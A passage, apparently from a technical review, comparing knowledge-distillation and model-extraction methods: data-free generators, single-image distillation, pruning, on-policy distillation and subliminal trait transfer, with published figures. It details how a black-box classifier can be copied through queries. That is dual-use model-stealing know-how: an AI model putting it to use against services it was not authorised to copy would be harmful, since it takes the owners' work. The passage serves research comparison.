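If the laboratory could query the classifier but had no suitable photographs, it could generate images and train a student on them, which is called data-free distillation. Researchers first developed this method for cases where a teacher's training data was confidential or too large to share, and later adapted it to model extraction.

### A generator and a student

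The usual method adds a second network, a generator, which turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The generator's weights move in the direction that increases the disagreement between student and teacher on its images.
2. The generator produces new images, the teacher answers them, and the student's weights move in the direction that reduces the disagreement.

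With $L$ as the measure of disagreement, $t$ as the teacher and $s$ as the student, the objective is

$$\min_{s}\,\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[L\big(t(G(z)),\,s(G(z))\big)\right]$$

This formula does not reward the generator for making images that look like cats or trucks. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) saw no similarity between their generator's images and the teacher's training photographs.

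The method needs many queries partly because it uses each of the teacher's outputs only once. Truong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 teacher was trained for 200 passes over 50,000 labelled images, or 10 million training examples in total. Their student trained on not many more, about 14 million, but each was a new image that required its own query to the teacher.

Training the generator takes further queries if the teacher's weights are unavailable. The generator needs the gradient of the disagreement, meaning how it would change if each pixel changed slightly. Someone with the teacher's weights can calculate this directly. Someone without them has to change the image a little and query the teacher again. For an image $x$ made of $d$ numbers, Truong and colleagues estimate the gradient from $m$ random directions $u_i$ and a small step $\epsilon$:

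$$\nabla_x L \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{L(x+\epsilon u_i)-L(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i$$

Each image used to train the generator requires $m+1$ queries. The student trained on five batches for every generator batch, so 5/7 of the queries went to training the student when $m = 1$, but only 5/16 when $m = 10$.

A single random direction is a very poor estimate of the gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and in that many dimensions a random direction is typically about 89 degrees from the true gradient. But the formula always makes the step go towards greater disagreement, which is enough over many steps. Reaching 85% accuracy took 10 million queries with one direction and 20 million with ten. Accuracy never rose above 20% when half of the steps were deliberately reversed.

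### What millions of queries achieve

Truong and colleagues' student reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 million queries to its teacher, which scored 95.5%. That is 400 queries for every labelled image used to train the teacher. At a tenth of a cent per query, they would cost $20,000. The task was easier on images of house numbers, where the student reached 95.2% with 2 million queries, one point below its teacher.

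The choice of $L$ made a large difference. $L$ was the sum of the absolute differences between the teacher's and student's logits, with the teacher's logits recovered from its probabilities. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, the CIFAR-10 student reached only 76.7%, probably because the gradient of that loss shrinks as the student approaches the teacher, leaving the generator little to learn from.

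This way of estimating gradients fails with hard labels, because a tiny change to an image almost never changes the label. In *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022) therefore trained the generator without using the teacher. They drew 50,000 pictures of overlapping triangles, rectangles and ellipses by computer, and trained the generator to produce images that another network could not distinguish from them. They also penalized the generator when the student assigned most of a batch to a few classes. In tests with smaller networks, this penalty added about 6 points. *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (2024) reports that a similar penalty is enough to match more complicated methods with much less computation.

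Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, removed the extra queries by training two students. If the students disagree about an image, at least one of them must disagree with the teacher. The generator can therefore look for disagreement between the students, whose gradients are available without any query. The same number of training steps then takes five queries for every seven in Truong and colleagues' method. These are the CIFAR-10 results, with accuracy in percent:

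| Method | Teacher's answers | Queries | Queries per original training image | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated gradients | Probabilities | 20 million | 400 | 88.1 | 95.5 |
| Drawn shapes | Hard labels | 8 million | 160 | 84.5 | 95.6 |
| Two students | Probabilities | 20 million | 400 | 91.3 | 95.5 |
| Two students | Hard labels | 20 million | 400 | 78.7 | 95.5 |

The 91.3% comes from averaging the two students' predictions, so part of the improvement may be the usual benefit of an ensemble.

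Other groups have had trouble reproducing such figures. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, ran Truong and colleagues' method with 20 million queries and got between 31% and 41% on CIFAR-10, depending on the teacher. In their tests, a later method called IDEAL, which trains the generator on the student's predictions, reached 62% to 65% with 250,000 queries. Beetham and colleagues got 79.6% from Sanyal and colleagues' method instead of the reported 84.5%. Truong and colleagues warn that accuracy can be sensitive to the training settings, and their query counts leave out the queries used to find good ones. A laboratory trying this for the first time would probably need more queries than the table shows, or get a worse student.

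Even the published figures are unimpressive next to the alternatives. MixMatch reached 88.9% accuracy with 250 true labels and unlabelled photographs, and Zhu and colleagues reached about 94% by training on the teacher's answers for 100,000 natural out-of-domain images. Training a generator makes sense only when inputs are hard to find in any form, and ordinary photographs are easy to find.

### Crops of one photograph

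In *The Augmented Image Prior*, Asano and Saeed (2021) used a single real picture instead of a trained generator. They cut it into many small pieces, which they rotated, skewed and recoloured. During training they also pasted parts of some pieces into others. The teacher and student always received the same altered piece, as in Beyer and colleagues' experiments. The student started from random weights and learned only from the teacher's probabilities, without labels.

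A student distilled on one picture of jungle animals reached 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and 73.8% on CIFAR-100. A student distilled on each task's real training images reached 95.3% and 78.1%, about the same as the teachers. For ImageNet, the single image was a photograph of a busy Japanese street, which contains almost none of the dataset's 1,000 classes. A ResNet-50 student distilled on it reached 66.2% and a version twice as wide reached 69.0%, compared with 69.5% for the ResNet-18 teacher.

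One photograph thus gave a better CIFAR-10 student than any of the trained generators above, though the networks and training settings differ. But it doesn't save queries, because the teacher has to process every altered piece. Asano and Saeed trained some of their CIFAR-10 students for 1,000 passes of 50,000 pieces each, which takes 50 million queries. Like the repeated crops in Beyer and colleagues' flower experiment, this method suits someone who can run the teacher on their own machines.

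The choice of picture mattered a great deal on both tasks, and even more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. These students were smaller, and the figures are accuracy in percent:

| Source picture | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 69.3 | 19.5 |
| Distant galaxies | 88.2 | 39.7 |
| Bridge | 92.2 | 57.9 |
| City street | 93.1 | 64.9 |
| Jungle animals | 93.3 | 66.1 |

The galaxy picture is mostly black sky, while the street and jungle pictures are full of detail. Across 23 other pictures, accuracy tended to be higher for those with larger compressed files, a rough measure of detail.

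With the same ResNet-50 teacher, training on pieces of 1,000 ImageNet photographs gave 50.9% after 50 passes, and training on pieces of the street scene gave 45.6%. Asano and Saeed report that the street scene did better than the 1,000 photographs, but the two students in that comparison had different teachers. After 20 passes, the street scene (34.0%) fell between ten photographs (27.3%) and a hundred (36.1%), so one detailed picture worked about as well as several dozen ordinary ones.

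The detail in the training images can be synthetic. A student trained on images from an untrained generator network reached 60.4% on ImageNet after 200 passes, only about six points less than with the street scene. The student seems to need edges, textures and shapes of many sizes, because these activate the parts of the teacher that respond to real objects. When Asano and Saeed plotted the CIFAR-10 student's internal representations, the training pieces clustered in the middle, with the real photographs around them. The student must be extrapolating, as the one trained on clothing did when it classified digits.

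The approach also works for sound, though less well. A student trained on pieces of one five-minute recording of people speaking 11 Germanic languages recognized spoken commands with 84.2% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for its teacher. A student trained on a news broadcast of the same length reached 82.9%.

### Why noise fails

Truong and colleagues queried their CIFAR-10 teacher with images of random pixels, and the student scored 10.0%, no better than guessing. On house numbers, a student trained on the same kind of noise scored 84.1%. They suggest that digits are simple enough for a student to learn even from noise.

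Noise images work less well on harder tasks because they differ only in their finest detail. Suppose every pixel has a random brightness between 0 and 1. Single pixels have a standard deviation of 0.29, but the average over a block of 8 by 8 pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.04, so nearly all blocks are the same medium grey. The parts of a network that respond to large shapes receive almost the same input from every noise image, and the student learns little about them. Yavuz, Sarıyıldız and Larlus (2026), in *IDeaL*, describe the same problem in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches. With noise, the network's representations of all the patches are nearly identical.

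The experiments with drawn shapes support this explanation. Sanyal and colleagues' student reached 80.3% accuracy with large shapes, 56.3% with small ones and 85.9% with both. Asano and Saeed's noise picture did far better on CIFAR-10 than Truong and colleagues' noise, probably because enlarging pieces of the picture creates blotches and pasting them together creates edges. On ImageNet, however, the noise picture gave only 0.1% accuracy, the same as guessing. An equal blend of noise and the street scene gave 22.3% after 50 passes, compared with 56.8% for the street scene alone.

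A trained generator can do better than noise for two reasons. Its layers usually enlarge a small image, which makes neighbouring pixels similar, and it is trained to produce images the student still gets wrong. At first, though, the generator has learned nothing. *DiMEx* (2026) calls this the cold start and describes the first queries as pure noise. Their quality must depend on the generator's design, since Asano and Saeed's untrained generator worked quite well.

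### Many classes, hard labels and large images

Accuracy falls sharply when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, Beetham and colleagues' students reached 45.3% with probabilities and 9.8% with hard labels, from a teacher with 78.0% accuracy. They attribute this to the generator, which is trained to produce confusing images but not to spread them evenly over the 100 classes. Sanyal and colleagues use a penalty that encourages an even spread, and their student reached 43.6% with hard labels and 10 million queries, still 35 points below the teacher.

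Hard labels also reduce accuracy more as the number of classes grows when the inputs come from a single picture. In Asano and Saeed's experiments, replacing the teacher's probabilities with hard labels lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, 7.9 on CIFAR-100 and 25.2 on ImageNet. Pieces of the picture, like other out-of-domain images, don't belong to any of the classes, so no hard label is correct for them.

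Larger images make the search harder. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 numbers, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, so a gradient estimated from one direction is even less accurate. Full access to the teacher's weights removes the need to estimate the gradient, but training on large images still takes a lot of computation. *CAE-DFKD* (2025) describes a method with this access that reached 64.7% accuracy on a dataset of 64-pixel-wide images in 200 classes, half a percentage point above the previous best. It notes that similar work rarely includes results for full ImageNet because producing them takes too much computation.

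Newer methods put more structure into the images from the start. *Diverse Image Priors for Black-box Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses only the teacher's hard labels. The method blends noise of different sizes, from a single colour filling the image down to single pixels, then warps the results and combines them along irregular outlines. A first student learns from the teacher's labels on these images, then helps to make the images more varied and supplies soft labels for the final student. On Imagenette, which has ten ImageNet classes at high resolution, the final student was 21.3 points more accurate than the best earlier method. This is good evidence that image size is becoming less of an obstacle, but a test with only ten classes provides little evidence about the other obstacle, the number of classes.

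Yavuz and colleagues start with drawings of overlapping shapes and use the weights of four teachers to adjust the pixels so that each teacher's representations differ as much as possible between patches within an image and between whole images. The student learns to match the teachers' internal representations instead of their class probabilities. A student distilled on 1,000 of these images matched or beat one distilled on 1,000 real ImageNet photographs. With a million generated images, the student beat the weakest teacher on every task except ImageNet classification, but real photographs still produced better students. For someone who has the teachers' weights, generated images can apparently replace a small collection of real photographs, but not yet a large one.

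Another recent approach uses images from a public image generator. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) describes making 200,000 images per task with Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written descriptions, and querying the teacher once for each. That is a hundredth of the 20 million queries Truong and colleagues used. But Stable Diffusion learned from an enormous number of real pictures, so the method is data-free only for the person using it. The descriptions can also serve as labels, since a picture made from the words "a photo of a truck" usually shows a truck. To find out what the teacher adds, the laboratory would have to train a second student on the same pictures with the descriptions as labels.

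## What a copy of the teacher's weights adds

If the strong classifier is a public model, the laboratory can download its weights and stop paying for queries. Most of the recent evidence on other uses for the weights comes from language models, because the companies that train them usually want the same model in several sizes.

### Unlimited answers

Anyone with a copy of the weights can compute every logit, unrounded, for any input. For a language model, this is far more information than a text-only service provides. The teacher in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so it produces 256,000 logits at every position, but its text shows only the chosen token.

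Someone with the weights also never has to train on the same answer twice. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much repetition hurts in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*. They trained Gemma 3 students of three sizes on about 200,000 tokens of a commercial model's written answers, and varied how much of that text was distinct. They then measured how much each student's loss had changed since before distillation on questions that require combining several facts.

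Distillation on a small transfer set, which each student went through about twelve times, raised the loss by 0.29 for the smallest student, 2.55 for the middle one and 4.85 for the largest. A rise of 2.55 is serious damage, since it means the student gives the correct token, on average, about a thirteenth of the probability it gave before. With nine times as much distinct text and the same total amount of training, the loss of all three students fell by about 1, which makes the correct token about 2.7 times as probable on average.

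On two other collections of questions, however, more distinct text reduced the harm but never produced a gain. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, cut the damage to mathematics and code performance by a factor of about ten, so gentler training settings might allow more repetition.

The teacher in this experiment was a paid service, so the result doesn't depend on having the weights. But someone who has them can cheaply get new answers from the teacher instead of training on the same ones repeatedly. This is probably why Beyer and colleagues' million passes over the flower photographs did no harm, since their teacher labelled new crops on each pass.

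### Matching the teacher's internal activity

A query returns only what comes out of the last layer. With the weights, the student can also learn to reproduce the activity of earlier layers, which is called feature matching:

1. Pair each chosen layer of the student with a layer of the teacher.
2. Run both networks on the same input and record the activity of the paired layers.
3. If the layers differ in width, multiply the student's activity by a matrix that converts it to the teacher's width. The matrix is trained together with the student.
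4. Add the remaining difference to the distillation loss.

In the work of Muralidharan and colleagues, the teacher represents each token with 6,144 numbers and an 8-billion-parameter student with 4,096, so the matrix turns 4,096 numbers into 6,144. They combined three penalties:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + L_{\text{logits}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{features}}$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the cross-entropy on the actual next token, and $\alpha$ is the ratio of the second penalty to the third, recomputed during training so that neither outweighs the other.

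Feature matching helped only when the student had far fewer layers than the teacher. Otherwise, training on $L_{\text{logits}}$ alone worked best, with no added loss on the true next token. But these students started with layers taken from the teacher, so their features were already similar to the teacher's. A student that starts from random weights might gain more from feature matching. However, Lanzillotta and colleagues' students, trained on images, came to resemble their teacher internally after learning from its outputs alone.

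### Starting from a pruned teacher

Pruning means removing parts of a trained network. Muralidharan and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, used it to turn Nemotron-4, a model with 15.6 billion parameters, into two smaller models called Minitron. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run 1,024 samples of text through the teacher and record the activity of its parts.
2. Score each part. Neurons and attention heads (the units that relate tokens to each other) get a higher score if they are more active. A layer gets a higher score if removing it makes the model's predictions worse.
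3. List the designs that fit the desired size, and make each one by cutting away the lowest-scoring parts. There were 15 candidates for the 8-billion-parameter model.
4. Train every candidate briefly, on 1.8 billion tokens, and keep the best. The ranking right after cutting is unreliable, because it changes considerably during the first 300 training steps.
5. Distil the original model into the chosen candidate.

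The table compares the larger Minitron with its teacher and with Nemotron-3, an earlier Nvidia model of nearly the same size that was trained from scratch. Scores are in percent.

| | Teacher | Minitron 8B | Nemotron-3 8B, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 8 trillion | 94 billion | 3.8 trillion |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.6 | 63.8 | 54.7 |
| Choosing the right ending (HellaSwag) | 84.6 | 80.7 | 78.5 |
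| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 48.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 58.8 | 52.6 | 52.8 |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 35.4 | 31.6 | 20.7 |

Minitron needed a fortieth of the tokens and did better on four of these five tests. The "16%" improvement in MMLU that Nvidia advertises is relative and equals 9 points. But Nemotron-3 belongs to an older generation with different training text, which could account for some of the difference. The 94 billion tokens are also in addition to the 8 trillion used to train the teacher. For a company that trains all three sizes, Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that the method reduces total computation by a factor of 1.8. Somebody who downloads the teacher saves much more computation, because Nvidia has already trained it.

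A second experiment, with 4-billion-parameter models, is a fairer test. Except in the second row, the runs used equal computation, so the distilled models were trained on fewer tokens to offset the computation needed to run the teacher.

| Starting weights | Training targets | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Text | 150 billion | 46.2 | 24.4 |
| Random | Text | 400 billion | 48.2 | 26.2 |
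| Pruned from 15B | Text | 150 billion | 50.9 | 24.6 |
| Pruned from 15B | Teacher's probabilities | 100 billion | 51.0 | 37.8 |
| Pruned from Minitron 8B | Teacher's probabilities | 100 billion | 52.0 | 42.5 |

Nearly all of the gain on HellaSwag comes from the inherited weights, while the gain on MMLU comes with the teacher's probabilities, which add 13 points. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, and the first three models all scored around that level, so the test may have missed differences in their knowledge. The experiment has no student that starts from random weights and learns from the teacher's probabilities, so it can't show whether the 13 points depend on the inherited weights.

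The inherited weights matter most when there is little text to train on. After only 1.8 billion tokens, a pruned model of about 8 billion parameters had a loss of 2.05, while a model of similar size trained from random weights had a loss of 3.95. This difference means the pruned model gave the correct token nearly seven times as much probability on average.

Nvidia soon applied the method to another company's model. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes cutting Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to about 4 billion parameters, and finds that making layers thinner works better than removing them, as it had with Nemotron. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies nearly the same method to a Polish model, again with the teacher's probabilities as the only training target.

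### Having the teacher score the student's own text

A student that trains on a teacher's answers sees only the situations the teacher gets into. Suppose that it makes an arithmetic slip in line two of a solution, one the teacher would never make. Nothing in its training shows how to continue from there, and the error can grow with every line. On-policy distillation avoids this by training on the student's own text. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes the steps:

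1. The student writes an answer to a question.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes how probable it would have found each token, given the tokens before it.
3. Each token gets a penalty, and the student's weights change so as to make heavily penalized tokens less likely.

With $q$ as the student's probability and $p$ as the teacher's, the penalty for token $x_i$ is

$$\log q(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) - \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

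If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the penalty is 3.9. If both give it 0.5, the penalty is zero. The average penalty over the student's own text is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the teacher and student swapped. It penalizes the student for writing what the teacher wouldn't, but doesn't require the student to cover everything the teacher might write.

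In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, a student treats a puzzle about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic. The words that start the wrong line of reasoning get heavy penalties, while the wrong final answer gets almost none because it follows from what came before. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, rewards or penalizes a whole answer according to whether it is correct, so it doesn't show where the student went wrong.

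The method can work without the teacher's weights, but it needs the teacher's scores for text the teacher didn't generate. A service that returns only its own text doesn't provide those scores.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two methods on an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on teachers' written answers, using only mathematics and programming questions. AIME is a difficult school mathematics competition. All scores are percentages.

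| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | not given |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| After on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the computation. That figure excludes the computation used to make the teacher, which had gone through reinforcement learning, so the saving applies only to someone who already has a teacher. The Qwen report also argues that distillation widens the range of problems the student can solve. With 64 attempts per problem, the share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once rose from 90.0% to 93.3% after distillation, a difference of one problem out of 30, and did not change after reinforcement learning.

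Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment with public models. Training on written answers to 400,000 questions brought a student to 60% on AIME 2024, and on-policy distillation with about 77,000 questions then brought it to 70%. Thinking Machines Lab extrapolates that reaching 70% by training on more written answers instead would have taken about two million questions. By this estimate, the additional training would have used 9 times as much computation as on-policy distillation if the answers already existed, or 30 times as much if the teacher first had to write them. These ratios exclude the first 400,000 questions, which both methods share. With those included and the teacher's writing counted throughout, training only on written answers would take a little over four times as much computation as switching to on-policy distillation.

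The method has since become a standard part of training language models, but it doesn't always work. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the teacher and student need compatible ways of reasoning, and the teacher must be able to do something the student hasn't already met in training, not just score higher on tests. The second condition makes sense because a teacher that would have written much the same text as the student imposes almost no penalties.

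### Shared starting weights

A student can sometimes learn from a teacher's outputs even if they have nothing to do with the task. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, reran the experiment 100 times:

1. They created a small network with random weights and 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no meaning.
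2. They trained a copy of it, the teacher, on 50,000 labelled digits. This training used only the ten digit outputs.
3. They trained a second copy, the student, on 60,000 images of random noise to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs.

The student trained without any digit images, labels or digit outputs from the teacher. It still classified 55% of test digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing, although individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

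Cloud and colleagues found that this works only if the student starts from the same random weights as the teacher. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in their version of the experiment, described in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. Accuracy was 75.2% with shared starting weights and 9.5% with different ones.

A tiny network with one adjustable weight $w$ shows why. Suppose its digit logit is $2w$, its meaningless output is $3w$, and the teacher and student both start at $w = 1$. Training on digits moves the teacher to $w = 1.5$, which raises its meaningless output from 3 to 4.5. To match 4.5, the student must also move to $w = 1.5$, so its digit logit rises from 2 to 3, as the teacher's did. Now take an unrelated student that also starts at $w = 1$, but whose random connections make its meaningless output $-3w$. To produce 4.5, it must move to $w = -1.5$, so its digit logit falls from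 2 to $-3$, and it learns the opposite of the task even though it matches the teacher's meaningless output exactly.

In a real network, let $\Delta$ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let $J$ describe how the meaningless outputs for a noise image respond to each weight. A student that still has the starting weights differs from the teacher on that image by about $J\Delta$. One small training step of size $\eta$ on the squared difference changes its weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, and the part of this change that points along $\Delta$ is proportional to

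$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from what the teacher learned. This argument fails when the two start from different weights, because the difference in their outputs then mostly reflects their random starting points.

This covers only the first small step, and Kitkana and Arora measured what happens afterwards. The student's steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition 78% of the time, but they were on average about 89.6 degrees from the direction that improves it, so each one helped very little. When they removed the component in that direction from every step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that these small contributions together produce the whole effect.

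Results from language models are less consistent. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that counts letters with 97.6% accuracy. A student with the same base model got better at counting letters after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, though it remained far less accurate than the teacher. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.8% before training. These results agree with the digit experiment, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that, in Pythia models, a preference for an animal passed to students with different starting weights and even different sizes from the teacher's.

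*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) suggests that the difference is one of degree. A Qwen model instructed to love cats wrote a million sequences of numbers. After training on them, another Qwen model named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers, while a Llama model did so in only a few percent. Models that have read similar text may develop partly similar features even from different starting weights. To learn skills, which are what the laboratory wants, a student unrelated to the teacher still needs inputs and outputs relevant to the task.

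### How many examples distillation needs in theory

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, asks when distilling a network takes fewer examples than learning the task from scratch. In his definition, the person distilling has full access to the teacher, including its weights, and $n$ random inputs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, they must choose a student from a permitted class that disagrees with the teacher on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new inputs. Someone learning from scratch has the same inputs and their labels, but not the teacher.

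If the permitted students can imitate every possible teacher as closely as desired, the number of inputs needed is at most

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil$$

For 95% agreement with the teacher and a 1% chance of failure, 93 inputs are enough, however complicated the teacher is. Learning from scratch has no such guarantee, and sometimes no number of examples is enough. However, the theorem doesn't limit computation, so 93 inputs may be enough only for a procedure that nobody could run.

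The condition is also very strict. When the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is for digital pictures of a fixed size, it holds only if the permitted students include the teacher itself. Distillation then needs no examples, because one can keep the teacher. A laboratory that wants a smaller network usually has no permitted student that matches the teacher exactly, so it has to find the best approximation. Boix-Adserà proves that finding it can take a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs. His proof uses an artificial worst case, so it doesn't show that ordinary networks are this hard to distil.

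He gets a more useful result for networks that have learned a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. If a weighted sum of the network's internal activity reveals the result of each step in the tree, his method can extract the whole tree in a reasonable time. The best known guarantee for learning such trees from random examples is much worse. In his tests, networks learned random trees from 100,000 to a million examples with 100 yes-or-no inputs each. The method recovered all the trees with up to four levels of questions. With five levels, four of the five extracted trees were right on every input, and the other was right on 97%. This advantage depends on having the weights, because queries don't reveal internal activity. But the trees were tiny, and few image classifiers are likely to contain one.

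### When to keep the teacher

The laboratory does not need distillation if it can use the teacher itself. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the usual reasons for wanting a small model are that it can improve privacy by running on local machines, is easier to keep updating, and costs less per answer. None of these justifies training a student if the downloaded classifier already runs fast enough on the laboratory's own computers.

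If the classifier was trained for a somewhat different task, the laboratory can fine-tune it on the 1,000 labelled photographs. With about 1,000 flower photographs, the adapted teachers of Lanzillotta and colleagues and of Beyer and colleagues both did better than their students. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, the teacher that worked best had 8 billion parameters, the same as the student, so anyone who only wanted a good mathematics model of that size could also have used the teacher.

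A teacher that is slightly too large may also be usable without a student if it is quantized, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. The simplest form of quantization rounds the weights without any training. Cheng and colleagues tried this on 14 language models. With 8 or 6 bits per weight instead of the usual 16, the loss stayed within 0.01 of the original. With 4 bits, the damage ranged from negligible in one 32-billion-parameter model to severe in the smallest model, and 3 bits ruined 12 of the 14.

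They also compared quantized, pruned and distilled models that take up the same storage. On mathematics and code, no other method beat quantization by more than 0.05 in loss. Distilled students had a clearly lower loss on questions that combine several facts, but their written answers were correct no more often than before distillation. If image classifiers tolerate quantization as well as these models do, the laboratory can shrink its teacher to about 40% of its size without a transfer set. To get a network a tenth of the teacher's size, it will have to train a student.

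## How the student's starting point and the size gap change the result

A laboratory that wants a network a tenth of the teacher's size has to choose the student's starting weights as well as its teacher. The student can start from random or pre-trained weights and train with or without a teacher, which gives four combinations. Papers on distillation usually report only some of these, and the one they most often leave out is the pre-trained student without a teacher.

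### Four students on the same labels

*Well-Read Students Learn Better* (Turc, Chang and colleagues, 2019) trained students with and without pre-training, and with and without a teacher, on several language tasks. The teacher was a 340-million-parameter BERT model fine-tuned on each task's labels. The students came in 24 sizes, from 4 to 110 million parameters. The pre-trained students had first learned to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles. Students without a teacher saw only the labelled examples, while those with a teacher learned from its probabilities on a much larger transfer set.

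The pre-trained student with a teacher did best on every task. The table shows whether a student with only pre-training or one with only a teacher did better, averaged over student sizes.

| Task | Human labels | Inputs the teacher labelled | More accurate student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 2,500 | 1.3 million, partly out-of-domain | Pre-trained, no teacher, by 8% |
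| The same, with three possible answers (MNLI) | 390,000 | 1.3 million, partly out-of-domain | Pre-trained, no teacher, by 12% |
| Opinions in book reviews | 50,000 | 8 million, in-domain | Random weights, with teacher, by 3% |

On RTE, the distilled student saw about 500 times as many task examples as the pre-trained student but scored lower. The teacher had learned a great deal from pre-training, but the student could learn this only from the teacher's predictions for the transfer inputs. Eight million book reviews were enough for that. With 1 million, even the largest student that started from random weights stayed 4% behind the teacher. A pre-trained student with only 11 million parameters matched the teacher after 5 million reviews.

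Pre-training also protects a student against a badly chosen transfer set. When Turc and colleagues replaced the book reviews with paragraphs from Wikipedia, the student that started with random weights was 1.8% less accurate than one trained on the 50,000 labels without a teacher. The pre-trained student lost less accuracy from the change, and after a final round of training on the labels, it was about 1.5% more accurate than a pre-trained student trained without a teacher.

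The teacher adds little to a pre-trained student when there are no inputs beyond the labelled examples. In a separate experiment, Turc and colleagues distilled a 12-layer BERT into a pre-trained 6-layer one, using only the labelled examples as the transfer set. Test accuracy on RTE rose from 64.2% to 65.3%, and the average over six tasks rose from 81.6 to 82.1.

They found no low-compute substitute for pre-training the whole student. Pre-training only the vectors that represent single words gave less than a quarter of the benefit of full pre-training on MNLI, and only 5% for the smallest student. When the smallest student started from the bottom layers of a larger pre-trained model, it lost more than 73% of the benefit. Nvidia's more careful pruning worked much better.

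Separate image experiments on CIFAR-10 cover three of the four students at about the laboratory's scale. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' experiments, students starting from random weights reached 56.9% accuracy with labels for 1,200 images and 61.7% with a teacher's probabilities. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues started a ResNet-18 from ImageNet weights and trained it on teachers' hard labels for 1,000 images, reaching about 82%. Those teachers were right well over 90% of the time, so human labels should have worked about as well.

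In this comparison, pre-training therefore adds roughly 20 to 25 points, and the teacher's probabilities add about five. However, the networks and settings differ. Jagielski and colleagues' better-tuned network reached 73.5% from random weights with 1,000 images, which reduces the advantage of pre-training to about nine points. *Visualizing the embedding space to explain the effect of knowledge distillation* (2021) reports a similar result on CIFAR-100, where a pre-trained ResNet-18 beat a network of another design that had not been pre-trained when labels were few.

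A small pre-trained model is often the most important baseline for a distilled student. Many such models are free to download (Turc and colleagues released all 24 of theirs), and they need neither queries to a teacher nor a transfer set. A laboratory that compares its distilled student only with a network trained from random weights could pay for 50,000 answers and end up with a worse model than one it could have downloaded for free.

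Researchers disagree about whether a teacher helps more when the student is pre-trained. In *Towards Comparable Knowledge Distillation in Semantic Image Segmentation* (2023), which studies networks that classify every pixel of a street scene, simple distillation improved a pre-trained student but not one that started with random weights. However, the paper cites earlier work that found larger gains for students that started with random weights. The results may conflict because a pre-trained student learns more easily from the teacher but is already more accurate, so it has less to gain.

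### Matching the student to its teacher and its data

The teacher's starting point matters too. Oliynyk and colleagues trained three teachers on CIFAR-10, two from random weights and one from ImageNet weights, and collected only their hard labels. The student in the next table is SimpleNet, a 5-million-parameter network that always started from random weights. It trained on labels for 45,000 images, either real CIFAR-10 photographs or pictures the researchers made with an image generator. All figures are percentages, and fidelity is measured on real test photographs.

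| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy, real images | Fidelity, real images | Fidelity, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, random start | 91.8 | 90.3 | 90.6 | 68.4 |
| ResNet-34, random start | 93.6 | 90.5 | 91.4 | 68.3 |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained | 97.1 | 90.1 | 90.3 | 51.0 |

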